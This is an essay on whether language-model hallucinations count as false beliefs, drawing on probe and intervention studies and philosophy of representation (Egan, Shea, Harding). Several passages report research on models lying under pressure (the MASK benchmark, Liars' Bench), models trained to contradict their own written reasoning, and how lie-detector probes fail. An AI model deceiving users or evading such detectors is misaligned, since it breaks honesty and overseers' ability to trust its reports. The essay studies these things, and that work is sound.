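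*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) kept to one subject at a time and varied the difficulty. Probes generalized much less well once a task took a few more steps. Checking that 17 + 5 = 22 takes one step, for example, while checking that 17 + 5 − 9 + 4 = 17 takes three. A model may have to work out whether the longer statement is true before its activations can carry that information.

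Probes can sometimes detect errors that repeated questions do not reveal. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters, compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Probes were at least 80% accurate on every natural-language benchmark, while methods based on repeated answers were mostly near chance. One benchmark was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. This is encouraging for detecting learned falsehoods, but a probe trained and tested on one benchmark may learn how that benchmark's false answers are typically worded.

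A probe with only two labels must classify a sentence about an unknown person as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in earlier work and propose a probe that can also classify a statement as neither. The third label could help distinguish missing information from a learned falsehood.

### Changing an activation

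As with decoding from a brain, the rest of the network may never use what a probe reads. To find out, researchers change the activations and look at what happens to the output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses such changes to test three conditions for saying that a set of activations represents a property in a particular task:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
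2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition. Suppose half of the statements in a test are true, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each before we know the activations. The probe's average loss is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once we know them. If the probe gave every correct label a probability of 0.88, its loss would be −log₂ 0.88, or about 0.18 bits, and the activations would carry at least about 0.82 bits of information about truth. This kind of information is compatible with mistakes, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that Dretske's stricter notion would rule them out.

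To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher alters the model's internal activations so that probes become less certain about that property while their predictions about other properties stay nearly the same. If the model was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, after "the man with the children", a model that uses the number of the subject should give "is" a higher probability than "are". If removing the information about number makes the two equally likely, the model was using it. If the model switches from "is" to "was" instead, the change has probably disturbed something else.

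Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activation. In her hypothetical example, BERT, an older language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Suppose, for simplicity, that one activation indicates the part of speech and another indicates whether the subject is singular. At "waltzes" the first activation is −2, and a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.12. We change this activation to 2, which raises the probability to 0.88, and leave the other activation unchanged.

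If BERT now gives "grammatical" a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the activation misrepresented the word. If the probability stays at 0.3, BERT was not using that activation here, and the mistake came from elsewhere. A real network spreads information about a property over many activations and can read it in more than one way. Harding therefore requires that the change move every successful probe towards the right label, as long as the probe plausibly reads the activations as the rest of the network does.

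In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions for representation. He imagines a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with an accurate one, while a driver who misuses an accurate map will get lost. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. His example is consistent with Harding's third condition, which requires only that error be possible. But it is a problem for her test, because the map is wrong about the side streets even though correcting them would not improve the highway driver's journey.

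Egan could accept all of these tests. They show which activations correlate with nouns and which outputs change when someone alters those activations. These are causal facts, which belong in the theory proper. She would treat "BERT misrepresented 'waltzes' as a verb" as a gloss on them. For a realist like Shea, misrepresentation consists in facts of this sort. Harding does not choose between these views, but parts of her framework suit Egan. The researcher specifies the task, and the amount of evidence needed to call something a representation depends on "our explanatory interests". Harding also notes that when a network works normally on inputs unlike those it usually receives, some philosophers would call its activations mistaken, while others, including those who follow Neander's early work, would usually deny it.

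Interventions can also help distinguish failed recall from missing information. If changing an activation makes a model write "Canberra", the model may have had the answer all along, but only if the change did not supply it. Making the same change for every question is one way to avoid supplying it. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted the activations of a model called Alpaca in directions that probes had associated with truth, and its share of truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The same shift could not contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the model must already have had some of them. But the benchmark also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so part of the increase may have come from less informative answers.

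### A signal for familiar names

Two research groups have used interventions to study how a model answers when it has no information. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested Google's Gemma 2 models, asking for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's place of birth. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock, to look for patterns that separated known names from unknown ones.

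One pattern appeared almost only with known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only with unknown ones, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The film title *12 Angry Men* counted as familiar, but *20 Angry Men* did not. The same two patterns worked for all four types of name.

Ferrando and colleagues added these patterns to the activations of chat models as they responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the pattern for unknown names made the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost every time. Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this pattern made it refuse much less often. Adding the pattern for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added patterns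 were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the changes were very different from anything that would happen in ordinary use.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation built from 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognizable topic, and traced how the features affected one another. Some features that lead Claude to refuse seem to be active by default when a user asks it something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress these refusal features. Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognize, it apologizes and says it cannot find a record of him.

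Suppose the default signal has a strength of 10, Claude refuses if more than 5 remains, and a familiar name reduces the signal. "Michael Batkin" reduces it by 0, so Claude refuses. "Michael Jordan" reduces it by 9, leaving 1, so Claude answers. A name that reduces it by 6 leaves 4, so Claude also answers, even if it has nothing correct to say.

Something like this happened when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. In the Batkin case, they instead activated the features for known answers, and Claude named an apparently random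 sport.

These interventions give much better evidence about the cause of an error than a probe alone, but only for a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues had to make strong changes to get interesting effects, and activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The error about Karpathy's paper may therefore be typical of how Claude 3.5 Haiku hallucinates, or it may just be one of the cases the method could explain.

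Whether the signal in the Karpathy case was false depends on what it represented. It was accurate if it represented that the name is familiar, since Claude does respond to Karpathy's name as a familiar one, but false if it represented that Claude had the answer. We can also describe what happened without assigning the signal any content. Claude can usually recall facts about familiar names, and the process that lets it answer questions about Jordan also let it answer here, even though Claude couldn't recall the fact it needed. We face the same choice in describing the frog's response to the pellet.

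Harding's test does not settle what the signal represents, because we have to choose a property before we know what correction to make. If the property is having the answer, the correction is to weaken the signal. Claude then declines instead of naming the wrong paper, so the signal counts as a misrepresentation. If the property is being a familiar name, the signal is already right.

Shea's account gives a realist a way to choose what the signal represents. Anthropic trained Claude to avoid making up answers. During this training, answering was a success when Claude had the answer, and the familiarity of a name mattered only because it usually went with having the answer. Shea says that the frog's state represents a fly rather than something black, and by the same reasoning the signal represents that Claude has the answer. The signal was therefore false in the Karpathy case, no matter who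 is explaining it.

A finding by Ferrando and colleagues complicates this argument because their patterns came from base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. In those models, the pattern for unknown names made later parts of the network attend less to the name, which made facts about it harder to retrieve. Post-training seems to have given this existing mechanism a second use. If Claude's features developed in the same way, its training history supports one content for recalling facts and perhaps another for deciding whether to refuse. Shea could allow the content to change when the use changes. Egan would say that the content depends on which of the two abilities we want to explain, and these experiments don't rule that out.

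### Models that are told to get it wrong

Researchers often identify pretence by comparing a model's answers in different circumstances. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset called Liars' Bench, in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. By this standard, a model that never answers "Canberra" cannot lie about Australia's capital. The definition separates pretence from missing information and from learned falsehoods without referring to what the model believes.

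This kind of error is difficult to detect with probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers both came from a model playing the same character. If false answers appear only when a model is playing a character, a probe can do well just by detecting the instructions to play that character. But detecting those instructions doesn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones when every answer comes with them.

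*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related failure. A probe fitted only to cases where a model follows instructions may learn to detect the answer that the instructions call for. If the instructions then call for the false answer to every yes-or-no question, a probe that identifies the required answer 90% of the time will identify the true answer only 10% of the time. A different probe may still find the truth in the activations. A failed probe therefore does not show that the model has lost the right answer, and even a successful probe would not show that the model uses it.

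A model can also mislead someone without writing anything false. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, it could reply that Sydney is the country's largest city. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would classify the sentence about Sydney as true, even though the user might conclude from it that Sydney is the capital.

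The widest of these tests, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), compared four lie detectors on 31 open models, the largest with a trillion parameters. The detectors were two probes, a method based on the probabilities of the model's output, and a judge that read the model's chain of reasoning. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes and the probability method did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed. The judge still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies). But Cooney had used the same written reasoning to verify the models' hidden beliefs, which favoured a judge that read it.

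## Whether a hallucination is a false belief

Researchers who build lie detectors for language models assume that a model can believe one thing and write another. Whether Egan's account rules this out depends on what Egan takes a belief to be. If content is only a gloss, it may seem that nothing inside a model is really about Australia or its capital, so a model that names Sydney as the capital has written a false sentence without believing anything false.

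### Belief and the thermometer

Orlandi reports that Egan, in the third chapter of her 2025 book, extends her comparison with measurement from mathematical content to belief. When we say that a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property of the room. The number has features that the temperature lacks. For instance, 20 is even, but the same temperature is 293.15 on the Kelvin scale. Similarly, when we say "she believes that it is raining", we use a sentence to pick out a "causal complex" in her, such as the states that lead her to take an umbrella, shut the windows and say yes when asked whether it is wet outside. Fodor thought that everyday talk of belief presupposes sentence-like structures in the mind, but Egan thinks it doesn't commit us to any view of how the brain realizes beliefs.

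The comparison helps with an old puzzle about how beliefs can cause anything. Many philosophers treat a belief as a relation between a person and a proposition. *Numbers and Propositions*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, raises the problem of how such a state could have effects if propositions are abstract objects with no location in space or time. On Egan's account, the causal complex makes someone pick up an umbrella. The proposition that it is raining no more causes this than the number 20 warms the room.

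Orlandi finds the comparison incomplete. We can choose freely between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it is unclear what a second scale for beliefs would be. We also use the words "it is raining" to specify the state of someone who hopes that it is raining, so the words don't distinguish hope from belief. Egan should also explain why these words pick out the complex behind rain-related behaviour and not, in Orlandi's example, one that produces uncontrollable laughter. A realist can answer that the believer stands in a substantive relation to a representation of the rain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend such a theory in *Against dispositionalism*, where the relation depends on how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Their theory could also distinguish belief from hope, since rain on the window normally produces the belief but not the hope.

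Egan could give the causal answer that the complex usually arises when it is raining and leads to behaviour that succeeds when it is raining. Similarly, a thermometer works because mercury expands steadily as it warms. But Shea thinks that such facts fix content, so Orlandi could accept the answer and say that it describes the missing relation. This would repeat their dispute about the frog, which we don't have to settle before asking about language models.

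### An argument that proves too much

If a model's hallucinations can't be false beliefs because a false belief must have content and the content of the model's states is only a gloss, then people can't have false beliefs either. A tourist who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia also has a causal complex that we gloss with a sentence. Carrie Figdor, introducing Egan's book on the New Books Network, writes that for Egan these glosses play "ineliminable roles" in commonsense psychology, although we should not take them literally. We say that the tourist is wrong because this helps us predict what she will do and correct her. If that is a good enough reason in her case, a model's states don't fail to be beliefs just because their content is a gloss.

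The comparison with temperature suggests a better test, which is whether ascribing a belief predicts many things at once. A room's temperature predicts what any thermometer in it will show, whether butter will soften there and which way heat will flow through an open door. An iron bar with one end in ice and the other in boiling water has no single temperature, and any number we gave it would be wrong about most of the bar. Similarly, ascribing a single belief to a model could predict much of its behavior concerning some facts but be wrong about most of its behavior concerning others.

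Claude 3.5 Haiku mistakenly credited Andrej Karpathy with the ImageNet paper, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. If Claude believed that Karpathy wrote the paper, it should give the same answer when a user rewords the question or starts from the paper and asks who wrote it, and it should include Karpathy when asked to draft invitations to the paper's authors. But if it names the three real authors whenever a question starts from the paper, ascribing the belief to it correctly predicts only its original answer.

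Its response to correction is harder to interpret. A model that apologizes and withdraws the citation may have responded to the evidence, or it may give in to any user who objects. We can test this by also objecting to a true answer. If it gives up "Canberra" just as quickly, we learn little from the withdrawal about what it held about Karpathy. The error may return in a new conversation because the model starts from the same weights each time. That does not show that it had no belief, since people with severe amnesia also forget corrections and we still say they were mistaken.

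### One citation and four standards

The philosophers who tested the early truth probes have proposed standards for finding beliefs inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside partly because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. To learn how confident someone is in a claim, an economist can ask her for a probability x and promise to pay her

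1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − x² dollars if it is false.

If she is 70% confident and reports 0.7, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she can expect only 0.70 dollars, so she earns more on average by being honest. A model cannot receive the money and may not be motivated by it. Developers could use the same formula as a reward in training, but training changes the model, so its later answers may not show how confident it was before.

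Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model has something like a belief if it internally tags sentences as true or false and uses the tags to decide what to write. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

The accuracy requirement applies to the tags as a group. On questions where the model should have learned the answer, such as who wrote famous papers, most tags should be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. One wrong citation among many right ones is therefore no evidence against belief. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement with Donald Davidson's principle that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if we take most of them to be true. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but decided that reasonableness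 is much harder to test than truth and does less to explain success.

Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with one another. A model that tags "Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper" as true should tag "Karpathy did not write the ImageNet paper" as false, and should give a rewording the same tag as the original. It should also be able to tag combinations, such as the claim about Karpathy joined by "and" to a claim about Canberra. The early truth probes did badly with negated sentences, but the fault may have been in the probes, so this doesn't show that the model's own tags were incoherent.

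Uniformity means that one way of reading the tags should work for papers, cities and arithmetic alike. The probes described earlier only partly achieve this. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since it lets researchers read a model's tags on questions whose answers nobody knows. They expect that better techniques could reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss. A model could then start to meet the standard because the techniques had improved, even if the model had not changed. This makes sense if, as Egan thinks, belief ascriptions partly serve the people who make them, but it would be strange if the standard described only the model.

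Use requires the tags to affect what the model writes in the way that beliefs should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If researchers reverse the model's tag for "75 is bigger than 50", the model should recommend the $75 player "because it is cheaper". In the Karpathy case, reversing the tag should remove his name from the invitations as well as from the original answer.

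The intervention that made Claude decline the Karpathy question changed features for familiar names and known answers. This result is good evidence that Claude was processing the question as one it could answer, but not that Claude had stored Karpathy's authorship as a fact. Even if we gloss the signal from these features as the false belief "I know this", the citation could be a guess.

### Whether a model can know, or care

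Ackermann and Emanuilov would say that applying these standards to a language model is a category mistake. They argue that a transformer puts "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" near one another because the words often occur together, and that its low confidence in a token reflects a lack of precedent in the text, not ignorance. They conclude that it cannot know anything and so cannot "mis-know" anything. On their view, the same process of completing patterns produces both true answers and hallucinations, and hallucinations occur where the patterns are sparse.

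Herrmann and Levinstein deny that we can infer how a system does something from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so is useful. A model could likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Ackermann and Emanuilov also claim that nothing inside a transformer corresponds to "I do not know", which is hard to reconcile with the signals for unfamiliar names in Gemma and Claude. Their success in preventing false answers with an external store of facts doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. A forgetful librarian who had to check every claim against a catalogue would also stop making false ones, even though she has beliefs.

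Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a different charge in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is Bullshit". They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter does not. A bullshitter can still have beliefs, since a salesman who will say anything may know what a car is worth. The charge concerns what guides a model's output. When developers reward correct answers, truth affects which outputs become more probable, at least for questions the developers can check. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that the developers care about truth and the model only has the habits they trained into it.

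Yetman argues more narrowly that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models, so memorized answers cannot explain all of it. On his account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations are beliefs, or on whether they are about the world or only text.

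A hallucination could depend on representations without being a false belief. For example, Karpathy has worked on image recognition, which is also the subject of the ImageNet paper. A model could represent both facts accurately and still wrongly attribute the paper to him.

Of these writers, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, are the most willing to ascribe mental states to models. (Two of the four work at Google.) The four argue that because chatbots behave in ways we normally explain by beliefs, we may ascribe beliefs to chatbots unless there is good reason not to. They limit this to states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as beliefs and desires, and advise more caution about consciousness.

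Erratic performance is one possible defeater. If a student does well only on his tutor's own arithmetic tests, the tutor may suspect that he memorized the answers. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation leaves the ability intact. In a well-known memory experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake", and often report confidently but wrongly that "sleep" was on it. The usual explanation is that the related words activate "sleep" by association. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel with some hallucinations, and note that such errors do not show that people or models lack other kinds of reasoning.

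The parallel weakens Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument, because completing a pattern can evidently lead to what everyone would call a false belief. But the parallel doesn't show that models have beliefs. We say that the people in the experiment believe "sleep" was on the list because they would bet on it, defend it and be surprised to find the word missing if they saw the list again. We would have to look for something similar in a model.

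Grzankowski and colleagues include David Chalmers among the philosophers who take seriously the possibility that language models have mental states. In a 2025 paper on "propositional interpretability", Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing them or finding them probable. He challenges researchers to log these attitudes over time. With such a log, we could check whether Claude believed, when it answered, that Karpathy wrote the ImageNet paper.

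### Telling a lie from a mistake

Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for wanting to know what a model holds true. Suppose a company uses a model to interview job applicants, and the model rejects someone, citing lack of experience, when the applicant's race actually affected the result. We can call the stated reason insincere only if we have some idea, apart from the model's output, of what it holds true.

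Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, offer a way to measure this from answers alone. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples contains a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that puts the model under pressure to say something false about it. Most examples also have neutral questions about the same matter. If the model answers the main question the same way three times, and its answers to two related questions fit, they count the shared answer as its belief. (They use the related questions only for yes-or-no propositions.)

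A program then compares the belief with the truth and with the model's answer under pressure. The method would classify answers about the capital of Australia as follows.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra each time | Canberra | accurate and honest |
| Canberra each time | Sydney | accurate, but a lie |
| Sydney each time | Sydney | inaccurate, but honest |
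| Sydney each time | Canberra | inaccurate, and a lie |
| Different cities | Sydney | no belief, so not a lie |

In the fourth row, the statement is true but still counts as a lie, because it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. The last row resembles the case in which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so by this method the model had no belief about the date. A model that always says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and answers related questions accordingly, does have a false belief. By this measure, then, only some hallucinations are false beliefs.

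The boundary between having a belief and lacking one is not sharp. If asked three times, a model that answers "visible" with a probability of 0.8 would give the same answer each time in only 52% of cases, so it would sometimes appear to have a belief and sometimes not. Agreement by chance can also look like belief. If a model answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, its three main answers would agree a quarter of the time. Both related answers would fit in a quarter of those cases, so one set in 16 would pass.

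The results for four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested show why it matters how we treat missing beliefs. The figures are percentages of the examples, and "neither" covers evasive answers and cases where the model had no belief.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
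| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples in which a model does not lie, so it includes examples where the model has no belief to contradict or gives no definite answer. Most of the tiny Llama model's examples were of these kinds, and it scored 86.9%, compared with 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the examples where a model was either honest or lying, Llama lied in 49% and Claude in 36%.

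Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). The correlation with honesty was weaker but still negative when Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief.

As a check, Ren and colleagues sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that removed the pressure and asked about its earlier statement. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases classed as honest or lying. This gives some support for ascribing beliefs to the model, because its neutral answers predicted what it would later say about its own conduct. However, the follow-up resembles another neutral question, so the two measures are not independent.

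The benchmark does not test for intent, although the definition of lying requires it. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, such as writing a press release. A deflationist can say that the model gives one answer to neutral questions and another under pressure, and that description covers everything the benchmark measures. Saying that the model knows better is still a useful gloss, because it lets us predict that the model will give the right answer again when the pressure is gone.

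Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, gives Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode an honesty score of about 95%, and the highest score is about 96%. On the same examples, the February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without thinking mode and 82% with it. But Scale Labs notes that about 25% to 35% of models' responses are evasive or show no belief, and the score counts these as not lying. If that range holds for the best model, its responses matched its beliefs in only about 61% to 71% of the examples.

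### What each description recommends

If Claude's citation was a false belief, its developers should change that belief, by correcting the training text or editing the weights that store the association. Ren and colleagues cite evidence from Kevin Meng and others that once a model has encoded a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, it uses that fact across different prompts. A successful edit should therefore also correct the invitations and the answers to reworded questions. If the citation was a guess, correcting it would not prevent the next wrong guess. Rewarding the model for admitting that it doesn't know would help more.

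Ackermann and Emanuilov's external check would suit a model that has no beliefs to correct. Describing a hallucination as a mismatch also leads us to consider the job people give the model. A chatbot that suggests research topics can leave out references, but one that compiles bibliographies needs to search a catalogue. A developer can make either change without deciding whether the model believes anything.

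Lying needs a different remedy, because a model that already gives the right answer to neutral questions does not need more facts. Ren and colleagues found that adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Training the models to have internal activations closer to those that such instructions produce raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, but neither method eliminated the lying. If a model were only guessing, these methods might at best make it report its guesses sincerely.

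### Hallucination, confabulation or error

In its ordinary sense, a hallucination is an experience of something that isn't there. The word fits an invented reference poorly, because a chatbot that writes one has not misperceived anything. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that some patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps, without meaning to deceive anyone. This is closer to what happens when a model lacks a fact and supplies a plausible substitute, and it distinguishes such cases from lying. But a patient who confabulates normally believes what she says, so using the word for a model's error presupposes that the model believes what it writes, which is the question at issue.

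Hicks and his co-authors object to both words because they suggest a system that is trying to describe the world and occasionally fails. Their own term has the opposite problem, since it implies that the system produces true answers with the same indifference as false ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov's term, "fictional completion", depends on their theory of the cause. "Error" depends on much less theory, but it also covers a slip in arithmetic, a broken memory chip and an outdated fact.

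"Hallucination" does little harm as a name for a kind of output, but it misleads when people take it as a diagnosis. Someone reporting the Karpathy case to a developer would do better to write that the model attributed a real paper to the wrong author, and to say whether it repeated the error when asked who wrote the paper.
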